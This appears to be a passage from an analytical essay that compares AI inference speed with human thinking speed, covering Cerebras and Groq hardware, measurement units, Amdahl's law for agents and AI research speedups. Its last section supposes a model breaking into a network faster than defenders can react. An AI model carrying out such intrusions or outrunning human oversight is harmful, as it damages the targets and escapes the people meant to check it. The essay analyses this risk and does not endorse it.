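The number of wafers also affects speed, because every token has to pass through all of them in turn and then return to the first. With 23 wafers and 5 microseconds per transfer, the transfers take 115 microseconds per token, which limits a CS-3 system to about 8,700 tokens per second. The CS-4's direct links raise the limit to about 21,700. Sol runs at 750 tokens per second, or 1,333 microseconds per token, and ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) indicates that it runs on the CS-3.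 Even if it used 23 wafers, the transfers would account for less than a tenth of the time per token. Most of that time must go to the work inside the wafers or to sharing them among customers.

A single stream would leave 22 of the 23 wafers idle at any moment, so sharing them among streams is hard to avoid. To keep them all busy, the operator has to run at least 23 streams, each at a different wafer, and every stream needs room for its own cache.

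On Groq's chips, the delays depend on how engineers divide the model. In a model with 100 layers and three exchanges per layer, as in the earlier estimate of physical limits, the exchanges take 105 microseconds per token if each needs one hop of 350 nanoseconds. That allows at most 9,500 tokens per second. Spreading every layer over eight racks would force many messages to pass through other chips, because each chip has direct links to only some of the others. With three hops per exchange, the limit falls to 3,200 tokens per second. Engineers can avoid this by giving each rack its own block of layers, as Cerebras does with wafers. Each token then crosses between racks only eight times. It can use only one rack's bandwidth at any moment, but at 40,000 TB per second that would hardly matter.

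Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) gives targets for the CS-5, due in 2027, of up to 5,000 tokens per second on the largest frontier models and 10,000 on small ones such as Gemma 4 31B. Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on the wafer in the CS-6 that follows, so that a model fits on fewer wafers. For the CS-4, Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026) relays the company's claim of more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 10 trillion parameters. NVIDIA says it has already shown speeds on stage at least as fast as Cerebras' target for small models.

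### Dividing the work between GPUs and SRAM chips

NVIDIA markets its Groq racks mainly for use alongside racks of Rubin GPUs, which have the memory that the Groq chips lack. When the company introduced the combination in March 2026, it targeted up to 1,500 tokens per second for agents (Techzine, 2026). NVIDIA describes three ways of dividing the work between them.

In the simplest arrangement, the GPUs process the prompt and send the finished KV cache to the SRAM chips, which do all the decoding. The cache moves only once per turn, but the transfer can still cause a noticeable wait. Moving a 42.9 GB cache onto a WSE-3 at 150 GB per second would take almost 0.3 seconds, though the compressed caches of DeepSeek's models would take much less. AMD and Cerebras plan to use this arrangement, with AMD's Helios GPU racks processing the prompt and Cerebras's wafers decoding (AMD, 2026).

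The two kinds of chip can also share the work on every token. The GPUs keep the KV cache in HBM and compute attention, while the SRAM chips hold the feed-forward networks. This makes room for long texts, but each token must travel back and forth between the racks in every layer with full attention. At 1,500 tokens per second, a model with 100 such layers would have 6.7 microseconds for each round trip and the computing that goes with it. If only one layer in four used full attention, as in Kimi K3, it would have 27 microseconds.

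The third method leaves the large model on the GPUs and runs only a small draft model on the SRAM chips. Suppose the large model takes 5 milliseconds per pass and the draft model 0.3 milliseconds per token. Drafting four tokens then adds about a quarter to the time of each pass, and at an acceptance rate of 80 per cent the large model produces tokens 2.7 times as fast. This method needs the fewest SRAM chips, but HBM still determines how long each pass of the large model takes.

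Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA expects these methods to make a two-trillion-parameter model run three to five times as fast as on Rubin GPUs alone, with 400,000 tokens of text in the cache. In its own post, NVIDIA labels its results for a model of that size a projection, based on a scaled-up version of GPT-OSS-120B. Cerebras and the start-up Gimlet Labs similarly plan a cloud service that combines GPUs with wafers, and they aim for up to 3,000 tokens per second, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cerebras Teams Up With Gimlet Labs For AI Inference Cloud*.

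Mixed systems are also less flexible than a fleet of GPUs. An operator fixes the ratio of GPUs to SRAM chips when buying the hardware, but Xie and colleagues point out that demand keeps shifting. For instance, reasoning models increased decoding's share of the work. An operator who had only GPUs could respond by moving some of them from prefill to decoding.

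## Converting tokens per second into human thinking speed

On Cerebras' wafers, GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 750 tokens per second. That is about 660 times as fast as an average person types, 225 times as fast as people talk and, if Steinhardt's figure of 380 words per minute is right, 89 times as fast as they think. The model may well be slower than a person if speed is measured by arithmetic performed. A claim like "a hundred times faster than a human" is therefore only meaningful if it specifies a unit and a human rate in that unit.

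### Words

A token averages three quarters of a word, so dividing words per minute by 45 gives tokens per second.

Silent reading has the most evidence of the human rates. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute on average and fiction at 260, both below the 300 that textbooks often give. They read aloud at 183. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180, and other estimates of speech are similar. For typing, The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish team that analysed 136 million keystrokes by 168,000 volunteers. The volunteers averaged 51 words per minute, and a small fraction reached 120 or more.

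The last column of the table compares each rate with Sol's 750 tokens per second.

| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Tokens per second at 100 times the rate | Sol's speed relative to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, average | 51 | 1.1 | 110 | 660 |
| Typing, expert | 120 | 2.7 | 270 | 280 |
| Speech | 150 | 3.3 | 330 | 225 |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 4.1 | 410 | 184 |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | 530 | 142 |
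| Thinking, according to Steinhardt | 380 | 8.4 | 840 | 89 |

If speech is the measure of human thinking speed, a thousand times human speed is 3,300 tokens per second and ten thousand times is 33,000. Artificial Analysis measured Gemma 4 31B at 3,431 tokens per second, just over a thousand times human speed. Taalas' 17,000 tokens per second is about half of ten thousand times human speed, with a model of only 8 billion parameters.

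None of these activities is thinking. An expert types more than twice as fast as the average person but doesn't necessarily think twice as fast. Speakers have to move their mouths and let listeners keep up, although listeners can follow faster speech than they usually hear. *A Lingering Question Addressed* reports that comprehension stays high at up to 275 words per minute. That is close to the rate of silent reading, which suggests that both rates depend mainly on how fast people can understand language.

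Comparing human reading with a model's writing is also a mismatch, because the counterpart of reading is prefill, when the model processes its input. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-5.6 Terra began its reply 11.2 seconds after receiving 850,000 tokens, or about 640,000 words. A person reading at 238 words per minute would need almost 45 hours, so Terra was about 14,000 times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares's factor of 10,000 thus already holds for taking in text. But prefill processes tokens in parallel, and Terra only had to answer "OK", so the test doesn't show how much it could have done with what it read.

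Inner speech is closer to thinking, but its words are hard to count. *The ConDialInt Model* (Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues, 2019) describes forms ranging from full sentences that a person seems to hear in their own voice to condensed fragments that keep the meaning but drop most of the words, grammar and sound. Some experiments comparing the rates of inner and spoken language support condensation, though the evidence is mixed. If someone's inner voice ran at 150 words per minute but left out 60 per cent of the words, it would convey as much as about 380 spoken words per minute. Steinhardt's rate is therefore plausible for condensed thought but too high for thinking in full sentences.

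### Information

Unlike words per minute, bits per second can in principle describe the thinking speed of a chess player or a racing driver. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each character carries far less information than the number of keys on a keyboard would imply. Claude Shannon measured about one bit per character, or ten bits per second for the typist. Meister also explained the result to The Transmitter by saying that a typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next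 second. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely options takes ten bits.

The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a typist who hits the same key slightly harder. The text stays the same, so the extra force adds no information.

To check that slow fingers weren't the cause, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements, or roughly 2<sup>65</sup>, so he took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a deck of cards in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second, and another memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, a rate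 of 4.9 bits per second.

Other entries in their survey are higher: 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech in 17 languages and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. Ten bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, and a ratio calculated from it could be off by a factor of four or five. The figures for language also depend on how predictable we assume language to be. At one bit per character, Brysbaert's reading speed of 238 words per minute comes to 20 bits per second, well below the survey's range for reading.

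Critics of such a low figure argue that it leaves out abilities such as photographic memory, detailed vision and unconscious control of movement. Memory champions do no better than about 10 bits per second, although some people are said to have photographic memories. A single report from 1970 implies a rate of about 100, but no later study has supported it. Eyesight is sharp only near the centre of gaze, even though most people feel that they see a whole scene in sharp detail. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals that let people stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would raise it vastly. He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. The conscious rate is the relevant one for a comparison with language models, because they do not have to control a body's balance.

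A single stream is also the right comparison for a person. Zheng and Meister review evidence that people pursue only one train of thought at a time; even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that nobody knows why. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, also in Scientific American, described the limit as "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation".

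At one bit per character, a token carries about 3.75 bits, so Sol at 750 tokens per second would produce about 2,800 bits per second, 280 times the human rate of 10. This doesn't independently support the factor in the table, because Zheng and Meister derived their human rate from the same expert typist. For ordinary prose, measuring in bits amounts to assuming a human rate of 120 words per minute.

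The blog post *Ultra Instinct* equates 10 bits per second with one token per second, which would make Sol 750 times as fast as a person. But this conversion assumes a vocabulary of 1,024 equally likely tokens. That is the same mistake as calculating a typist's information rate as if every key on the keyboard were equally likely.

Bits are more useful when they measure the result of a task. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before choosing one of four answers. At 750 tokens per second, this takes 13 seconds. The reasoning may contain tens of thousands of bits, but the choice contains at most two. If a person needs two minutes to choose equally well, the model is nine times as fast, not 280 times, because both produce the same amount of information and differ only in the time they take.

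### Reaction time

People still respond faster than many models. According to *Ultra Instinct* (July 2025), a typical large model took about half a second to produce its first token, so it could react once or twice per second. People in conversation react five to ten times per second, and they decide where to look or put their hands about ten times per second. A voice assistant can therefore generate dozens of tokens in the time it takes to say one word and still feel slow to talk to. Faster decoding doesn't remove the delay before the first token, because that delay comes before decoding starts.

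### Computation

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil prefers to compare the brain's estimated 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs per second with the FLOPs a model needs for each token. He wanted a measure that accounts for larger models doing more computation per token.

But estimates of the brain's computation vary widely. *Artificial Stupidity* cites an estimate of 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, extrapolated from the computing power that robots need to detect edges in images. It also cites Bostrom's upper estimate of about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, based on the number of synapses. The next table shows how many tokens per second three dense models would need to produce to match each estimate, at two operations per parameter per token.

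| Estimate for the brain (operations per second) | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 6,300 | 1,600 | 120 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 63,000 | 16,000 | 1,200 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 6.3 million | 1.6 million | 120,000 |

By the middle estimate, Taalas' chip runs Llama 3.1 8B at about a quarter of human thinking speed, although it writes 5,000 times as fast as people talk. By the lowest estimate, it is 2.7 times as fast as a person, and by the highest, it is almost 400 times slower. An instruction on a robot's processor, an event at a synapse and a low-precision multiplication are also different kinds of operation, and may do very different amounts of useful work.

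The main problem with this measure is that it penalizes efficiency, which better estimates of the brain wouldn't fix. If engineers could produce the same text at the same speed with half the arithmetic, the model would count as thinking half as fast. GLM-5 uses about 42 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token. A dense model with the same total would do nearly 18 times as much arithmetic per token, so at the same token rate it would count as thinking that much faster, even if its answers were no better.

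Arithmetic operations per second are a more natural measure of total capacity. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs per second each, eight billion people total 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs per second. Erdil suggests that if all AIs together did orders of magnitude more than that, their thinking would have become faster than humanity's in an important sense. But this would be the throughput of the whole system, and each copy could still be slow.

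### Finished work

The most direct way to compare a model with a skilled person is to give both the same task and divide the person's time by the model's, provided the results are equally good. For copying a manuscript, this is close to the ratio of their speeds in words per minute. An expert typist needs 25 minutes for 3,000 words, and a model writing 750 tokens per second needs 5.3 seconds, so the model is about 280 times as fast.

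Most work takes thought as well as writing, and models do much of their thinking in tokens that never appear in the result. The table shows how much faster a model would solve a problem that takes a specialist ten minutes, at 750 tokens per second and at the roughly 54 implied for standard Sol. The token counts are invented, and the times exclude prefill and waiting for tools.

| Tokens the model writes, including reasoning | Speedup at 54 tokens per second | Speedup at 750 tokens per second |
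|---|---|---|
| 300 | 108 | 1,500 |
| 5,000 | 6.5 | 90 |
| 25,000 | 1.3 | 18 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 4.5 |

On Steinhardt's scale, a person gets through about 5,000 tokens' worth of thought in ten minutes. A model that also needs 5,000 tokens therefore has the speedup its token rate suggests. In general,

speedup = (model's tokens per second ÷ person's tokens per second) × (person's tokens ÷ model's tokens).

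If a model's reasoning is five times as long as a person would need, its actual speedup is one fifth of what its token rate suggests. At standard speed, a long enough chain of reasoning makes the model slower than the specialist. The speedup can be larger than the token rate suggests when the model answers briefly, such as by recalling a fact that a person would have to work out.

Wrong answers lower the speedup further. If the model in the third row has a one-in-four chance of being right on each independent attempt, and someone can recognize a right answer immediately, it needs four attempts on average. At 750 tokens per second, its speedup falls from 18 to 4.5. An operator can recover much of the loss by running the attempts in parallel on several copies, but only if there is a quick way to tell which one succeeded.

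If either the model or the person has no chance of completing a task, the speedup on that task is undefined. A person who knows no Hungarian, for example, has no translation speed to compare with the model's. An average speedup can therefore include only tasks that both can do, so it can fall when a model improves. Suppose a model solves easy problems 100 times as fast as people, and a new version also solves hard ones, with long reasoning, at three times human speed. The new version's average speedup is lower even though it is no slower at any task.

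Researchers also rate models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would take, but this doesn't measure how fast the model works. A model that can complete eight-hour tasks might take ten minutes on one, making it 48 times as fast as a person, or ten hours, making it slower. A faster chip would cut the time but, unless there was a deadline, wouldn't let the model complete tasks it couldn't complete before.

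The ratio also differs enormously between tasks. In the comments on his post, Erdil points out that computers multiply 32-bit integers at least ten billion times as fast as people, while a language model in 2024 wrote only about 20 times as fast. He assumed that 50 tokens per second is about 20 words per second and that a fast typist writes one. But at three quarters of a word per token, 50 tokens is nearly 38 words, and one word per second is only slightly above the average typist's rate, so the gap in writing speed was more like 40-fold.

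### Should speed be adjusted for quality?

Erdil objects that token rates ignore quality. For example, a program can produce random tokens at almost any speed, and a model with fewer layers runs faster but usually gives worse answers.

One commenter on Erdil's post proposed accounting for quality by comparing times only on tasks that both people and models can do. The commenter thought models of the time were already 10 to 100 times as fast as people by that standard. Erdil objected that, by the same standard, a calculator would think faster than GPT-4. The commenter accepted this for arithmetic and suggested using the hardest tasks that both sides can do, which rules out most trivial victories.

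Another exchange concerned the claim that AI has done every task it has mastered far faster than people. Erdil called this a tautology, because people only say that AI has succeeded at a task once it does the task well enough to count. He also offered the chess programs of 1997 as a counterexample. Another commenter proposed a more careful version, that any machine-learning system that reaches human level at a task can also be run significantly faster than a human. This version excludes the 1997 programs, which were hand-written. The best candidate for an exception was correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. Some in the computer-chess community believed that experts using programs would still beat programs alone in correspondence games, but nobody had tested this properly.

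People trade speed for quality too. The psychologist Ronald Carver put reading rates at 138 words per minute for memorizing a text, 200 for learning from it and 650 for scanning it for a particular word. Brysbaert finds no evidence for so many distinct modes but accepts the difference between reading and scanning. A single human rate therefore leaves out this trade-off, just as a single token rate does, and a fair comparison would adjust both speeds for quality.

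Erdil and the commenter disagreed less than it seemed. Erdil cared about the definition because people use "AI thinks faster" to argue that AI will speed up history. The commenter agreed that this conclusion follows only if AI can do research by itself, and that its research speed is then what matters. The commenter expected models to do research 10 to 100 times as fast as people if they could do it without trying a great many possibilities first, but saw no reason to expect such a gain otherwise.

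On Steinhardt's scale, 840 tokens per second is a hundred times human speed if the model thinks as concisely as a person. Reasoning models have made that condition more important because they spend more tokens on harder problems. A model that needs ten times as many tokens for the same result would have to run at 8,400 tokens per second to match that speed. This is close to 10,000 tokens per second, above which large models are expected to need new algorithms as well as better hardware, according to Sankaralingam's study.

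## How much sooner a faster model finishes its work

Even a model that thinks as concisely as a person and a thousand times as fast would spend part of most jobs waiting. A programming agent, for example, writes a command, waits while a test runs, reads the result and writes again, and faster decoding shortens only the time it spends writing.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this effect in 1967, for programs that could use many processors for only part of their work. If a share p of the original time goes to work that becomes s times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, then

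overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s).

Suppose an agent spends an hour on a task, 45 minutes writing tokens and 15 minutes running tests. At ten times the token speed, the writing takes 4.5 minutes and the whole task takes 19.5, so the agent finishes 3.1 times as fast. Even if writing took no time, the tests would still take 15 minutes, so the speedup cannot exceed 4. In general, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 − p), where p is the fraction of the original time spent writing tokens.

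An agent can't easily run a tool (an outside program such as a search engine) while the model is writing. *SPORK* (2026) explains that the agent can't call a tool until the model has finished writing the call, and the model can't continue until the result comes back. Waiting times also vary widely. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the median tool call took 1.2 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more.

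### Where agents spend their time

In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with two open models of about 30 billion parameters, on two H100s. Across five sets of tasks, running the model took 71 to 98 per cent of the time. Nearly all of that was decoding, because the server kept the KV cache from earlier steps and had to process only the newly added text.

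These models were slow, however, which reduced the share of time spent waiting for tools. In two of the tests, one model wrote only 30 to 34 tokens per second. In the test with the most waiting, tools took 29 per cent of the time. If the model had been ten times as fast, they would have taken 80 per cent.

Two studies of agents that operate a desktop computer show how much the model's share of an agent's running time can vary. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), planning and reflection by the main model took up 76 to 96 per cent of one agent's time. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), Chang, Zhou and colleagues tested a different agent on the same kind of task and found that the simulated desktop took up more than 70 per cent of the time. The studies also used different models and servers, so the contrast doesn't show how much models sped up between the two.

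Results for programming depend partly on what counts as part of the task. *AgentCgroup* (2026) includes the time to start the agent and its isolated workspace, which took 31 to 48 per cent of the total. Running tests took the largest share of tool time. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) and *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) give figures for running tools alone.

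For each measurement, the last column of the table shows how many times faster the agent would finish if the model took no time, based on Amdahl's law.

| Work | Source | Time spent on other things | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Yuan and colleagues | 2–4% | 25–50 |
| Desktop control, 2025 | *OSWorld-Human* | 4–24% | 4–25 |
| Terminal and other tasks | *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* | 13–48% | 2.1–7.7 |
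| Web research | *SPORK* | 37% | 2.7 |
| Programming | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | 39% | 2.6 |
| Programming, including start-up | *AgentCgroup* | 55–60% | 1.7–1.8 |
| Answering questions from stored documents | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | 62% | 1.6 |
| Desktop control, 2026 | Chang and colleagues | over 70% | at most 1.4 |
| Machine-learning research | Chang and colleagues | 90% | 1.1 |

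In the last row, the agent spent nine-tenths of its time waiting for its experiments to run. None of these tests includes waiting for people, which can take far longer. Chang and colleagues also examined about 179,000 sessions that real users ran in a single day and found that they often sat idle for minutes or hours between steps.

The limits hold only if the agent keeps working in the same way. An agent with a fast model can reason longer before each test and so may need fewer tests. If the agent in the one-hour example ran five tests of three minutes each and could skip three of them, its waiting time would fall to 6 minutes and the greatest possible speedup would rise from 4 to 10. Engineers can also speed up the other parts of the work. Chang and colleagues cut total time by 29 to 40 per cent in one experiment by scheduling different kinds of task separately.

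### What Ultrafast gains from start to finish

OpenAI's Ultrafast tier, which runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras' wafers, makes it possible to work Amdahl's law backwards. Er reports that it finished tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as legal briefs and financial models, 5.6 times as fast from start to finish, with no loss of quality. OpenAI says that Ultrafast generates tokens up to 14 times as fast as its Standard tier. If both figures describe the same comparison, the share of the original time spent writing tokens was

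p = (1 − 1 ÷ 5.6) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ 14) = 0.88.

The other 12 per cent limits the speedup to 8.7, however fast the model becomes. Doubling the token speed again, to 28 times Standard, would raise the speedup only from 5.6 to 6.8.

But the two figures may not describe the same comparison. Cerebras ran the GDPval test itself and calls the slower system "GPT 5.6 Sol", without naming its tier. The test used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own fast mode. *The Sol Also Rises*, a commentary on the launch, puts that mode at about 100 tokens per second, which would make Ultrafast only 7.5 times as fast. Even if the comparison was with Standard, 750 tokens per second is a maximum, so Ultrafast may have averaged less than 14 times Standard's speed in the test.

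| Actual gain in token speed | Share of original time spent writing | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 14 times | 88% | 8.7 |
| 10 times | 91% | 11 |
| 7.5 times | 95% | 19 |

In all three cases, writing took up most of the time, so GDPval tasks resemble the top rows of the earlier table more than the bottom ones. The calculation assumes that both systems wrote about the same number of tokens and that Ultrafast sped up only the writing.

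Cerebras also timed Sol on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long. Ultrafast generated tokens 11 times as fast as Fable, but the two models may write answers of quite different lengths, so we can't tell from the difference between these ratios how much time either spent waiting.

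OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results in the morning, and that Ultrafast is helping them fit several rounds into a working day. That is plausible if the model's own searching and summarizing used to take up most of the night. For work like that done by Chang and colleagues' research agent, a 14-fold gain in token speed would cut the time to results by only 9 per cent.

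### When many copies can replace a fast one

Running more copies of the model can also finish work sooner, if the work divides into parts. OpenAI says its "ultra" setting for GPT-5.6 has several agents work on parts of a complex task at the same time so that it finishes sooner.

Some work can't be split among several workers. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, so several people could share the work. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so extra people would help little. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but only the easy ones go faster with more solvers.

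Under their formal definition, a problem of size N is parallel if a circuit can solve it in a number of successive steps that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of N, while the number of logic gates, which represents the number of operations, grows no faster than some power of N. All other problems are inherently serial. Adding N numbers is parallel because a circuit can add them in pairs, as with the sums in a matrix multiplication.

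One likely example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight fixed rules determine a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. To find the row's state after a million updates, a computer apparently has to work through them in order. Extra processors can update more cells at once, but they apparently can't skip updates. This depends on a widely believed but unproven assumption that some problems computers can solve in reasonable time have no parallel shortcut.

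Liu, Preechakul and colleagues conjecture that mathematical question answering and planning a sequence of decisions are inherently serial too. A single pass through a language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can't solve such problems in general with layers of any practical width. Writing out a chain of reasoning lets the model solve them, because each token adds another pass. Liu and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions about each pass, revising its output more times doesn't give a diffusion model this ability. But a diffusion model that writes one block after another presumably gains some serial steps from each new block.

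These results concern the hardest cases of each problem. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. How well copies can replace speed on real tasks therefore needs to be measured.

Wang and colleagues compared two methods using a 32-billion-parameter model on 500 high-school math competition problems. One method gave the model more tokens for a single chain of reasoning. The other ran many shorter chains in parallel and chose the most common answer. The parallel method used about nine times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy, but it finished 1.6 times as fast because the chains shared each reading of the weights.

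Going from one chain to 16 raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points and took almost no extra time. Going to 64 chains added little more. A sixteenfold increase in total output thus had the same effect as a 1.6-fold increase in serial speed. That is worthwhile on a machine whose arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but it is no evidence that a thousand copies could match one copy running a thousand times as fast. Voting also needs answers that software can compare, such as numbers, and fails if most chains make the same mistake.

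### Porting Bun in 11 days

In May 2026, a large programming project gained far more from parallel copies. The developers of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had written most of it in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had copies of Claude translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler catches many memory errors. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

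The original code had 535,496 lines. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year to rewrite it by hand. With about 50 automated workflows, many using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, the rewrite took 11 days, about one thirty-third of that estimate.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them up as a guide for other copies of Claude. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two other copies, told to look for errors, checked each translated file without seeing the translating copy's reasoning. Early on, copies sharing the same files disrupted one another's work, so Sumner banned the commands responsible. He then divided the work among four separate folders with 16 copies each.

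At its peak, this system produced about 1,300 lines of code per minute, or about 20 for each of its 64 copies. At ten tokens per line, each copy finished about 3.4 tokens of code per second, roughly the speed of human speech. The copies also had to reason, read and check their work, so they generated tokens faster than that, but the project didn't depend on any of them being unusually fast.

Bun suited this approach unusually well. The old code specified what nearly every new file had to do, so copies could translate different files without waiting for one another. Existing tests with a million checks could then show whether the translation worked. Designing a new program has neither advantage, because later decisions depend on earlier ones.

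Even here, writing code in parallel took a small part of the calendar time. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. Most of the remaining eight and a half days was presumably spent getting the program to run, passing the tests and cleaning up. Doubling the number of copies during translation would have saved at most one of the 11 days.

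Sumner's figure for human programmers is an estimate, and his employer sells the model he used. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation of the result itself. He found the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy of Claude Code on his computer, which is evidence that Anthropic had already released the new version to users.

### What fifty times the speed would be worth in AI research

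Research has fewer ready-made tests than a translation project, and its experiments need computing power. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the value of faster researchers to an AI company by first imagining slower ones. They compare three imaginary companies that differ in staff and time but use the same total computing, ten million H100-years.

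| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at today's median | Mixed, as today | All among the world's best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents one year at a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Each researcher does as much work in that year as a person would in 50. In the time a researcher takes to do a person's day of work, the company's ten million chips do only as much computing as 200,000 chips would in a full day.

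Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. If slowing researchers down does that much harm, he argues, speeding them up should help by a similar factor. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Both numbers are intuitions, but anyone who expects faster researchers to make little difference has to explain why more speed would stop helping just at today's level.

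In this estimate, most of the gain comes from speed and quality rather than the number of workers. Greenblatt assumes that a fiftyfold increase in staff multiplies effective labour by only 50<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 3.2, because large groups duplicate work and are hard to coordinate.

Only part of the fiftyfold speed comes from faster thinking. It also includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some allowance for better coordination. The AIs would therefore need to think no more than 17 times as fast as people, which on Steinhardt's scale is about 140 tokens per second for a model as concise as a person. Sol already writes five times that fast on Ultrafast, though that doesn't show whether it could do the research.

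The argument is weaker on computing power. Greenblatt and Lifland allow about ten H100s for each AI running at fifty times human speed, because they estimate that one running at human speed would need a fifth of an H100. This assumes that a faster AI needs no more computing power per token, but real machines produce far fewer tokens in total when each copy runs fast.

Experiments are a bigger difficulty because, by Amdahl's law, a researcher who spends 90 per cent of the time waiting for them can cut the total time by at most 10 per cent by thinking faster. A 20-fold speedup is possible only if fast researchers change how they experiment, for instance by running smaller trials and choosing them more carefully.

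Greenblatt argues that researchers have adapted to different amounts of computing before. The computing used in AI research grew more than ten-millionfold in the 12 years after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, so he doubts that progress depends on a narrow ratio of computing to labour. In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a reader objected that the important quantity is the number of experiments near the largest scale of their day, and that this number didn't grow. The reader argued that the extra chips would soon have stopped helping if nobody had been allowed to run anything larger than AlexNet, and doubted that anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of 2019's GPT-2.

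Greenblatt answered, with low confidence, that the company could aim for smaller models and run many experiments near that scale. It might then use about a thousandth of the training computation, a loss he equates with a little over four years of algorithmic progress. At twenty times the normal pace, the company would make up that loss in under three months. But this assumes, contrary to the objection, that experiments on smaller models can sustain that pace.

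Another commenter disputed the comparison with SlowCorp. Each of its researchers has 625,000 H100s but only one week, which is too short even to finish a normal training run. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have developed suitable methods. Placing SlowCorp in today's world therefore exaggerates the harm of being slow and may exaggerate the benefit of being fast. This seems a good reason to doubt the figure of 20, but not to expect a speedup near 1, because AutomatedCorp would also have time to adapt.

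### Speed as an advantage over people in a conflict

In a conflict, how quickly one side can act matters relative to how quickly the other can respond. Speed helps most in computer intrusion, where nearly every step happens in software. Suppose breaking into a network takes 20 steps, each requiring 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a two-second wait for the target's computers to respond.

| Intruder | Thinking per step | Total time |
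|---|---|---|
| Person, on Steinhardt's scale | 238 s | 80 minutes |
| Model at 54 tokens per second | 37 s | 13 minutes |
| Model at 750 tokens per second | 2.7 s | 93 seconds |
| Model with unlimited speed | 0 s | 40 seconds |

A security team that takes 15 minutes to react to an alert might stop the person in time, but not either model. Even an infinitely fast model would save less than a minute compared with one running at 750 tokens per second, because the network's delays account for 40 of the latter's 93 seconds.

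Defenders can also use fast models. Er suggests Ultrafast for security teams that have to contain an attack, and OpenAI's engineers already use it to read logs and prepare fixes when a system fails. But OpenAI says its engineers remain responsible for judgment and deployment, so each fix still has to wait for a person's decision, while an attacker needs no one's approval. Defenders could remove this delay by letting software act without permission, but it might shut down a healthy system.

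Faster thinking is least likely to give a decisive advantage where physical processes set the pace. If a weapons project takes 100 days, 90 of them in factories and laboratories, infinitely fast thinking saves ten days. The essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers a room from a Japanese animated series where a person can think for much longer than the time that passes outside. It finds surprisingly few uses for the room and none that would change the world, partly because Amdahl's law limits what thinking alone can do for science.

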